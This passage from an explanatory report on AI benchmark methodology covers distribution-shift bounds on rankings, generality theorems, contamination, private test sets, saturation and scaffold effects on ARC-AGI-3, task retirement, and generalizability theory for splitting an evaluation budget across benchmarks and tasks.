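Few suites are likely to match a user's work that closely. If V is calculated over individual tasks, it may be close to 1, because a suite rarely contains the exact problems a user will bring. The bound becomes useful only if the tasks are a sample from a wider distribution, or if V is calculated from the shares of broad kinds of task, such as coding and legal work. The second option also requires assuming that the average gap within each kind is the same in deployment as on the suite.

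Real leads often hold up under much larger shifts in weight, because the worst case requires all the moved weight to reduce A's lead as much as possible. Two systems usually solve many of the same tasks and fail many of the same ones, and moving weight among those tasks doesn't change the lead. In the example with 100 tasks, if A also solved all 48 tasks that B solved, A would still lead by 52 to 48, but no reweighting could put B ahead.

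The bound also becomes less strict if the gaps between the systems are smaller. If the gap on each kind of task lies between l and h, the 2 in the formula becomes h − l. In the earlier coding and legal example, B trailed by 20 points on coding, led by 25 on legal work, and was 2.5 points ahead with equal weights. The general bound guarantees that lead only for shifts below 0.0125. Since h − l is 0.45 here, B stays ahead for any shift between the two benchmarks below 0.025/0.45, or about 0.056. A overtakes B when coding gets more than about 55.6% of the weight.

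New kinds of work need not reverse a lead either. Suppose half of a deployment matches the suite and the other half is work the suite doesn't cover. V is then 0.5, which is 25 times the guaranteed limit for a 4-point lead. Even so, B overtakes A only if it is more than 4 points better on the new half.

This is unlikely if the same systems tend to do well on different tasks. Among people, this correlation, which psychologists call the positive manifold, is one of the most replicated findings in intelligence research. Hernández-Orallo (2019) investigates it in AI in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. He stresses that the correlation depends on who takes the tests as well as on the tests. For example, the psychologist Charles Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 between tests in a low-ability group, but 0.47 in a group of normal ability.

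If AI followed Spearman's pattern, a lead among the best systems would carry over to other benchmarks less reliably than a good system's lead over a poor one. Hernández-Orallo didn't find the pattern among agents in a 2015 video-game competition or in a set of simple artificial worlds, but those agents had little in common with today's language models. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmark rankings as fragile because they depend on which benchmarks people select. Unless other evidence shows that a lead carries over, a reader should treat a gap of a few points on a suite as a result about that suite alone.

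### Generality and cliff sets

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that claims of general intelligence are also relative to a distribution. Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks, robustness and adherence to constraints. Whether a system meets them depends on the set of tasks, the task distribution, the performance measure and the budget of resources such as computing time. For example, breadth requires a threshold score on tasks that carry at least 1 − δ of the distribution's total weight, where δ is the tolerated share of failures.

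By one theorem, a system can count as generally intelligent under one distribution of tasks but not under another. The proof compares a distribution that puts all its weight on a task the system does well with one that puts all its weight on a task it does badly. The result follows almost directly from including a distribution in the definition, but it is a useful reminder for people who call a system general without naming a range of tasks.

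Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" shifts in the task distribution can destroy generality by exposing cliff sets, which are groups of tasks that a system fails and a slight shift can bring in. The proof takes any task the system fails, gives it a share η of the weight, and scales down the others. The new distribution is at most η from the old one in total variation distance, and the system now fails tasks with at least a share η of the weight. If η is larger than δ, the system no longer meets the breadth condition.

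This result also follows almost directly from the definitions, and "arbitrarily small" overstates it. If a system fails on 2% of its work and the condition allows 5%, a shift of 0.03 or less cannot make it fail the condition. Arbitrarily small shifts are enough only if the system is already at the limit. "Cliff" is also misleading, because a shift of V lowers a system's average score by at most V, and only the pass-or-fail verdict changes abruptly.

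Majumdar's theorem against universal robustness has a gap. It states that a system isn't robust if some change to the tasks, such as a paraphrase, makes its results noticeably worse on any positive share of them. But the definition of robustness tolerates a share of such failures, and the proof works only when that share is zero. (A further theorem, that no program can decide in every case whether a system is generally intelligent, concerns certification rather than the choice of tasks.)

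A bound on transfer has more content, though it comes from earlier work in learning theory. Suppose a system adapts to n tasks drawn at random from a distribution. The expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average over the whole distribution is at most

√(2I/n)

where I is the amount of information about the particular tasks that the system has absorbed. Majumdar concludes that gains on the sampled tasks are unreliable evidence when I is small. The formula implies the opposite, because a small I makes the gap small. For someone choosing a suite, the danger is a system that has absorbed a great deal about the test tasks.

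Whitley and Watson report a theorem by Droste and colleagues that gives a better reason to worry that a method will fail on tasks similar to those it handles well. For any function that a search method handles well, there are many others on which the method fails, even though they differ from the first on only a few inputs. A function on 30-bit strings has about a billion inputs, and changing its values on at most 1,024 of them can leave the method with at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the best value in its first 1,024 steps. Many of the altered functions are only slightly more complex than the original. The theorem shows that a method can fail on a simple task that is similar to one it has solved, but not how often such tasks come up in practice.

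### Which distribution should a suite follow?

The theorems leave this choice open. One answer is to count simple tasks more heavily. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure called universal intelligence, which covers every task that a computer program can generate. In the notation used here, it is

U(A) = Σ 2^(−K(t)) × s_A(t)

where s_A(t) is system A's score on task t and K(t) is the task's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. This is the usual weighted sum, except that the weights may add up to less than 1. A task whose shortest program has 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. As Hernández-Orallo explains, some agents can be better than others overall under weights of this kind. In his 2016 survey, Hernández-Orallo defends them as more plausible than uniform ones, because physical laws and living things generate real problems.

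But the length of a program depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the reference machine. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between them. This matters little for tasks with very long programs, but simple tasks have most of the weight, and 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In the three-input example, a language with short programs for constant functions would favour the rule "repeat", while one with short programs for alternating functions would favour "reverse". Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable agent there is a reference machine under which that agent scores almost as high as any agent can. So anyone using the measure still has to choose a distribution, by choosing the language. Also, no program can compute K for every task, so a practical suite can only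 approximate these weights.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses difficulty instead of program length. If very hard tasks are rarer, the theorems' assumption of uniformity no longer holds, and a system can be good at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare this to a pocket calculator, which people consider general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers with too many digits. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem general. But they estimate difficulty from the results of a group of systems, so the estimates can change when other systems take the test.

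François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes tasks that rest on knowledge nearly all people share. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has seen. A system with enough training data or built-in rules can score well on a familiar task without learning efficiently, so he designed the first ARC puzzles to require only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and shapes. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

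Puzzles like these give people and machines a similar starting point, which makes comparisons of learning fairer. But relying on shared human knowledge limits the tasks to those that suit human minds, and someone has to supply the value that Chollet's formula gives each task. A buyer may not care how efficiently a system learned a skill, as long as it has the skill. Dhar and colleagues found that ARC scores and user votes follow different patterns, which is a reason not to substitute these puzzles for tests of ordinary work.

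A third answer is to model the suite on actual use. *Benchmarking that Matters* (2025), a paper on optimisation, distinguishes academic benchmarking, which aims at knowledge, from industrial benchmarking, which aims to support a decision about one particular problem. The deployment distribution is the natural choice for such a decision, if someone can measure it. If the suite matched that distribution exactly, V would be zero and even a small lead on the suite would hold in deployment, apart from sampling error.

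But a general-purpose system has many deployment distributions. Task weights that match the average user may fit neither a law firm nor a software company. Use also changes as systems improve, because people bring them work that earlier versions couldn't do. Weighting tasks by use gives almost no weight to rare ones, even if failing one would have serious consequences.

The last answer is to judge each system by its worst case, which doesn't require estimating how it will be used. Majumdar proves that, for a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest average over all possible distributions equals its lowest score on any single task. This result also follows almost directly from the definitions, since an average can't be lower than the lowest score and equals it when that score has all the weight. Ranking systems this way is usually too strict. Every system that scores zero on at least one task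 gets zero overall, and adding one very hard task can bring all systems down to the same level.

A milder version considers only distributions within some distance V of the suite's. A system that averages S on the suite then averages at least S − V on any of these distributions, and a lead of D remains at least D − 2V. A buyer who thinks a suite's weights are within 0.05 of the company's real work can therefore count on at least 85 from a system that scores 90, and needs a lead of more than 10 points to be sure which of two systems is better.

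## Which tasks belong in a suite, and when should they be retired?

A task belongs in a suite if its result would help support or refute the claim the suite is meant to test. "The system is good at mathematics" and "the system can check a small firm's invoices" require different tasks, though both involve arithmetic. Testers therefore need to settle the claim before they look for tasks. Later they have to decide when a task is no longer useful and should be retired, for example because every leading system passes it or because its answer is in the systems' training data.

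### From a claim to a set of tasks

Suppose a company wants to claim that a system can handle small firms' invoices. The testers start by writing the claim down, including what tools the system may use and what counts as success. Then they list the areas of work the claim covers, such as matching invoices to orders, spotting duplicates and converting foreign currencies. Someone who does this work should check the list, because an area missing from it gets no weight.

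Next, the testers collect candidate tasks in each area and draw some at random from each. This stratified sampling guarantees that no area is left out by chance. If they have no large pool to draw from, they can at least fix the rules for accepting a task before they see how any system does on it.

The answers and the scoring also need checking. If two experts solve each task separately, a disagreement points to an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. The scoring rule needs testing on correct answers with unusual wording and wrong answers that look right. Without such checks, errors can go unnoticed for a long time. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised "ambiguous or erroneous questions" in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that was already part of its index.

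A score also needs baselines, such as the results of random guessing and of people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation set baselines for a benchmark of small video games without instructions. Apart from the easy opening levels, the foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries. Ten people also tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished.

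The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule. If exactly two of the ten had finished each game, the average person would have solved 20% of them, and the statement would still be true. In fact, six or more people finished many of the games. A human baseline is easier to interpret if the testers also report who took part and how many failed.

Finally, the testers write down what they left out. ARC-AGI-3 excludes language, numbers and cultural symbols, so that knowledge of them gives no advantage. That suits a claim about learning unfamiliar rules, but the benchmark therefore gives no weight to tasks that require language and numbers, such as reading an invoice.

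### Tests that measure something else

Careful sampling doesn't help if the tasks require a different ability from the one in the claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition widely used as a benchmark. Students take it without a calculator, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve competition problems, but poor evidence that it can calculate with large numbers, which was difficult for language models at the time. The score therefore has weak construct validity as a measure of general mathematical ability, and adding more AIME questions would not fix that.

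A test can also require something the claim doesn't mention. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, such as JSON, so a model that gets the answer right but the format wrong may score zero. Testers can find this problem by testing the format separately or letting the model try again.

Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. Screening by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and then by people left 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered a set of 21 questions about these papers.

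| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Picks at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. About one in eight benchmarks took all their tasks from datasets that happened to be available.

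These figures are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if statistical tests were widely used, reviewer error could hardly have hidden it. More seriously, the review covers academic papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the agent benchmarks that companies use now.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the ability, test only that ability, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Error analysis is perhaps the most direct check. If a system fails invoice tasks mainly because it can't open the files, its score is weak evidence about its bookkeeping ability.

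In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) turned similar advice into a checklist of 46 criteria, based on earlier research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and other users. A benchmark gets 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and an average for each of four stages: design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They applied the checklist to 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. Their website has later assessments and corrections.

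The averages can conceal a serious flaw. One of the 14 design criteria is whether the benchmark defines the ability it tests. A benchmark that scored zero on that criterion and full marks on the other 13 would average 13.9 out of 15, well above the 10 that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. The list is therefore more useful for finding what a benchmark lacks than for certifying that it is valid.

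### Saturation and the system under test

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper on its second set of puzzles, reported a best score of 3% in May 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026, four teams in the foundation's annual competition had passed 85%, and the winner had 91.25%.

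The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to perfect in eight months. The table gives the foundation's results for two setups, which differ in the software around the model.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

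The scoring rule makes the rise look more abrupt. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. Halving its actions therefore quadruples the system's score until it approaches the human level. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight. Testers stop a system once it uses five times as many actions as a person. A system that finished only the first level of each such game, just within this limit, would finish a fifth of the levels but score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.3%.

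The two setups differ in what a model can remember. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning effort, switching to the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332. The 99.9% in the table came from a lower effort setting. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% with the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

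The score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. In July, OpenAI had argued for changing the setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's own setup kept it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

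Each setup supports a different claim. The standard setup shows how models perform under the same conditions, though those conditions may suit one model better than another. The adapter setup is closer to what a customer can get from the provider, but if each provider has its own adapter, a gap between two adapter scores may come from the software rather than the models. Comparing scores across setups supports neither claim. TNW notes that many outlets, including itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapter setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra's lead was still large on the standard setup, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

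Whether a benchmark is saturated can also depend on the setup. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. On the standard setup they score 70.3% and 49.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% by Faisal's figures.

When a scaffold includes strategies for a particular benchmark, the score partly measures the skill of the people who wrote them. In the foundation's early tests, one such scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had unchanged models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model or setting and kept the better result. That is a legitimate design for a system, but its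 score isn't comparable with one from a single run of one model. The public games they used are also easier than the private ones.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition entries, built on an openly available model, that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these results to many choices in design, training and how the model was run, rather than to any single component. A test report should therefore name the model version, reasoning effort, scaffold, tools, number of attempts and spending limit, because changing any of them may change the score.

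### Contamination

A high score is misleading if the system's training data included the test tasks or their answers. This contamination can happen by accident, since developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted. Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that a benchmark can lose its value even if none of its questions leak, because developers who keep whatever raises the score gradually fit their methods to the test.

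One way to detect contamination is to put a canary string, a unique random code, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the code, it was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. A model that can't reproduce it may still have been trained on the questions, because people often copy questions without the code.

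Another way is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, which testers can check by giving both sets to people.

A model's reasoning can also contain clues that it saw a benchmark in training. Testers give language models the coloured grids of ARC puzzles as grids of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't name the benchmark or explain which number stood for which colour. The model still wrote, correctly, that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. It had evidently learned about ARC puzzles in training, but it could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles, so this doesn't show that the private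 ones had leaked.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers may be able to train a model for a benchmark's private puzzles even if those puzzles never leak. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, the model has then practised nearly everything in the test. This defeats a benchmark like ARC, which is meant to test how a system copes with unfamiliar problems. It is not a problem for a benchmark that tests whether a system can handle invoices, because practising on thousands of invoices is ordinary preparation for that task.

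### The price of private test sets

Testers can prevent much of this by hiding the tasks from developers and the public. Tests with private tasks or held-out answers made up 40% of Artificial Analysis' index in September 2026 and 60% from October.

It is hardest to keep tasks secret when testing leading commercial models, which usually run only on their developers' servers. Testers have to send the tasks there, and a task may leak each time. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing such models, and 55 fully private games for the competition, where entries run without internet access. The best-known scores therefore come from the semi-private games rather than the fully private ones.

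Private tasks also make a test harder to check, because outsiders cannot see whether the tasks fit the claim, whether the answers are right or whether the scoring favours one developer. Reuel and colleagues ask benchmark developers to make their test data accessible so that others can reproduce the results, but developers who keep their tasks private can't fully do this. Readers have to trust whoever holds the tasks. For AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, that is Artificial Analysis, which also created the benchmark, runs the models and publishes the ranking.

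A public sample helps if it resembles the private set. Artificial Analysis says it calibrated the public part of AA-Omniscience to match the private part in accuracy and error patterns. The ARC Prize Foundation instead made its public games easier than the private ones and deliberately different from them. This makes it harder for developers to prepare, but outsiders learn little about what the private games require.

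Testers can also publish the questions and hold back only the answers. Outsiders can then judge whether the questions are relevant, though a developer could still pay experts to solve them. Other partial remedies are to let an independent auditor inspect the private tasks and to publish those tasks after they are retired.

### Retiring tasks

A task is worth retiring if it is contaminated, if its answer is wrong and nobody can fix it, or if people no longer do the work it represents. Saturation is also a good reason when the purpose is to rank systems. A practical rule is to replace a benchmark when the gaps between the leading systems are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same system. In September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it considered the benchmark saturated. It had earlier postponed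 changes to its index to keep it stable while companies released major models.

A solved task can still be useful, because a later system may fail it. This matters most in safety testing, where a new failure on an old task can be more important than a higher average score. Testers can drop such tasks from the ranking and still run them on every new system.

Removing solved tasks lowers scores even though the systems haven't changed. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience and made other revisions, models scored two points lower on average than on the old version. Reuel and colleagues recommend version numbers for small corrections, a new benchmark version for large changes, and a public notice when nobody maintains a benchmark anymore. They don't score benchmarks on retirement because the ones they assessed were still active. Comparing scores across a long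 series of versions requires a statistical model that puts them all on one scale.

CritPt v2, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics questions, illustrates how removing solved tasks affects a comparison. Artificial Analysis excluded the 30 questions that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts and uses the remaining 40 in its index. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on this hard subset and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. As with SuperGLUE, the scores partly reflect the choice of tasks that were hard for models at the time.

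Removing the 30 questions that all seven models answered correctly doesn't change their ranking, but it widens the gaps between their scores by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75. If GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were both among the seven, their subset scores correspond to about 84% and 78% on all 70 questions, so a gap of 11 points on the subset is about 6 on the full benchmark.

The cut can favour later models. Suppose a new model ties with Claude Opus 5.5 at 61% on the subset but solves only 24 of the other 30 questions. On the full benchmark, it would score 69%, almost nine points below Claude Opus 5.5.

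Chance also affects which questions remain. A question was removed only if all 35 attempts at it succeeded. If each model solves a question 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is still about a 30% chance that at least one fails and the question stays. The questions that stay this way would average about 96.6% success in the original attempts but 99% in a new run, so the same seven models would appear to improve slightly if retested. Testers can avoid this bias by publishing scores from new attempts only.

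The bias is much larger if testers keep only the tasks that a single model fails. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 tasks, including 25 that both solve. If the testers remove everything that A solves, A scores zero on the remaining 50 tasks and B scores 50%, although both scored 50% on the original set. The rule for CritPt avoids this among the seven models because it removes a question only if all of them solve it.

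Comparing models on all 70 questions would show whether a later model fails some of the 30 that earlier models solved. Artificial Analysis still lists the full CritPt v2 among the evaluations it reports outside the index, which makes that comparison possible for any model it tests on both.

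## Is a fixed budget better spent on more benchmarks or on more tasks in each?

Spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks is usually better when a ranking of models is meant to hold across many kinds of work. If the claim is about only one kind of work, it usually helps more to add tasks of that kind. Agents are expensive to test, so few testers can afford to do both for them.

### Where differences between scores come from

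Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variation in scores into parts with different causes. In a school exam, the causes include the pupils, the questions and the examiners. In a test of AI systems, they include the models, benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds. Interactions between these also contribute to the variation. For example, a model and a benchmark interact when the model does better on that one coding benchmark than its general level would suggest.

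Testers apply the theory in two steps. A generalizability study estimates the size of each part from existing results, and a decision study uses those estimates to project how reliable the scores would be with more or fewer tasks, scaffolds or runs. Before either step, testers have to decide which conditions count as interchangeable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, calls the choice of admissible prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one".

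Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agents. Reliability is the degree to which a ranking or score would persist under fresh tasks or conditions of the same kind. For a ranking of models, they measure it as

R = σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + error)

where σ² stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. σ²(M) is the variance in the models' general level, the part of their performance that persists across benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds. The error is the variance that could change the models' order if the testers had picked other benchmarks, tasks or scaffolds of the same kind. With b benchmarks, n tasks in each and k scaffolds, it is the sum of five terms.

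| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| σ²(M×B) / b | Some benchmarks suit some models better than others |
| σ²(M×S) / k | Some scaffolds suit some models better than others |
| σ²(M×B×S) / (bk) | A model and a scaffold work unusually well together on one benchmark |
| σ²(M×T) / (bn) | A model does unusually well or badly on particular tasks |
| σ²(rest) / (bnk) | Luck in single runs, and anything else the data cannot separate |

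Each term shrinks only when testers add more of what appears in its denominator, so extra tasks have no effect on the first three.

The table omits difficulty because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score and leaves their order unchanged, as long as all the models take the same tests with the same scaffolds. But difficulty does count as error if the score itself matters, such as when a model has to reach a fixed threshold. Hardy and colleagues find that scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks they compared, and that score reliability is near zero on several. A benchmark that ranks models well may therefore be poor evidence that one of them has passed a threshold.

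R is also the squared correlation between the models' scores and their general levels. If both are normally distributed, the test ranks two randomly chosen models correctly 75% of the time when R is 0.5 and 85% when R is 0.8.

### Ninety tasks in one benchmark or in nine

Suppose the budget allows N tasks with each scaffold, so that each benchmark gets n = N/b of them. The two task terms in the table then become σ²(M×T)/N and σ²(rest)/(Nk), whatever the number of benchmarks, and σ²(M×S)/k doesn't depend on that number either. The only part of the error that still does is

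(σ²(M×B) + σ²(M×B×S)/k) / b

which falls as b rises. Hardy and colleagues conclude that spreading the same tasks over more benchmarks makes the ranking more reliable whenever models differ in which benchmarks suit them.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the scaffold terms. The variance between models is 1, the model-by-benchmark variance is 1, and the task and residual variance together is 9. The budget covers 90 tasks. If all 90 come from one benchmark, the error is 1 + 9/90 = 1.1 and R is 1/2.1, or 0.48. With nine benchmarks of ten tasks each, the error is 1/9 + 9/90, or about 0.21, and R is 0.83.

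| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Error | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a single benchmark, R can't exceed 0.5 here, however many tasks the benchmark has, because the model-by-benchmark term stays at 1. Most of the gain from adding benchmarks comes early. Going from one to nine raises R by 0.35, and going from nine to ninety raises it by only 0.07.

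Taken literally, the derivation implies that the best split is ninety benchmarks with one task each. It assumes that each benchmark gets the same number of tasks, that every model attempts every task with the same scaffolds, and that the benchmarks are drawn from a population of similarly informative ones. If two benchmarks test nearly the same thing, the second adds less than the formula predicts.

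The derivation also assumes that a new benchmark costs nothing to set up, but someone has to install the software, check the scoring and fix what breaks. Suppose setting up each benchmark costs as much as running ten tasks, and the whole budget would pay for 100 tasks. One benchmark then leaves money for 90 tasks and gives an R of 0.48. Nine benchmarks leave money for only ten tasks in total and give an R of 0.50. The best choice is five benchmarks with ten tasks each, which gives an R of 0.72.

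### What agent leaderboards show

Hardy and colleagues fitted their model to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks, where a run is one attempt at a task by a model with a scaffold. Nearly all of the runs come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and these cover 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 benchmarks show the same general pattern, but they are a rough check because they have only three to eight tasks each.

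The team projects, using data from the nine larger benchmarks, that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine instead of one would raise R from about 0.44 to 0.75. If the scores are normally distributed, this would raise the share of model pairs ranked in the right order from 73% to 83%. These projections rely on estimated variances and were not tested in an experiment, and only nine of the 54 models have results on every benchmark.

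Running only 14 tasks from each benchmark could also save money. The team estimates that this would reach an R of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set of 1,117 tasks cost more than $47,000 to run.

The nine benchmarks are not equally informative, although the derivation assumes they are. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers, reduced the projected reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark did. A tester who replaced it with two noisier benchmarks could get a broader suite but a less reliable ranking.

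Hardy and colleagues also ranked models by estimated general level and by plain average score, and compared both rankings with four outside benchmarks. The average Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.79 for estimated level and 0.46 for average score. Both rankings pool the same benchmarks, so the comparison tests whether to correct for which tests and scaffolds each model happened to get, although they present it as support for pooling diverse benchmarks. It also covers only 6 to 20 models per outside benchmark, too few to establish the advantage of estimated level on any one of them.

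The evidence that more tasks would add little is more direct. The table shows five of the nine benchmarks. Here R measures only whether the models would stay in the same order on a given benchmark with new tasks and scaffolds, so differences in which benchmarks suit a model don't count as error.

| Benchmark | Tasks | R for models | R with unlimited tasks | R for model and scaffold together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
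| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The largest gain from unlimited tasks is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, a customer service test. Online-Mind2Web, a test of work on websites, already has 300 tasks, and an unlimited number would add only 0.005.

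These benchmarks still rank complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) well, with R for systems at least 0.935 on all nine. A company that will use a model with the tested scaffold can therefore put some trust in the ranking, but it is much less informative about which model is better regardless of scaffold.

### Paying for a second scaffold

Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the low estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each, so it is hard to separate a scaffold's effect from its benchmark's.

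*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, using both a simple scaffold that calls the model directly and OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

| Reasoning effort | Direct scaffold | Codex scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8% | 75.6% |
| Medium | 75.6% | 67.6% |
| High | 81.6% | 79.6% |

Codex was much better at low effort and worse at medium. The test had 50 tasks, so the gap at high effort is only one task. Even the larger gaps don't show that one scaffold is better for this model in general.

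Adding a second scaffold can raise R more than doubling the number of tasks does. Suppose a tester has a budget of 180 runs per model across nine benchmarks. Under Hardy and colleagues' central estimates of the variances, R is about 0.74 with 20 tasks per benchmark on one scaffold and about 0.81 with 10 tasks per benchmark on two. The difference depends heavily on the model-by-scaffold variance, which is very uncertain given the data. The tester also needs two scaffolds that work on all nine benchmarks.

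A similar limit applies when a language model judges the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 such judgments and found that extra questions cannot average out a judge's tendency to favour particular systems. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. The limit on a single judge's reliability there was 0.80 with a panel of six current judges, but 0.60 when the panel also included three others, one of them deliberately weak. When judges chose between two answers instead of rating each one, the limit rose to 0.986, though a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

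### Small subsets that keep the ranking

Testers who already have a large benchmark can often run a small part of it and get nearly the same ranking. Hardy and colleagues drew random subsets of tasks from each of their nine benchmarks 500 times. With 15 tasks from each, the average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.93, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. With five tasks from each, these figures fell to 0.79 and 64%.

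Choosing tasks by difficulty can work better than drawing them at random. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solve a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them succeed but only about 0.01 when 1% do. A task that nearly every agent fails does little to separate them. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. On an eighth, SciCode, only four of the 65 tasks were in the range, and the correlation was 0.74. Before the rule can be applied, someone has to run at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark to find out how hard the tasks are.

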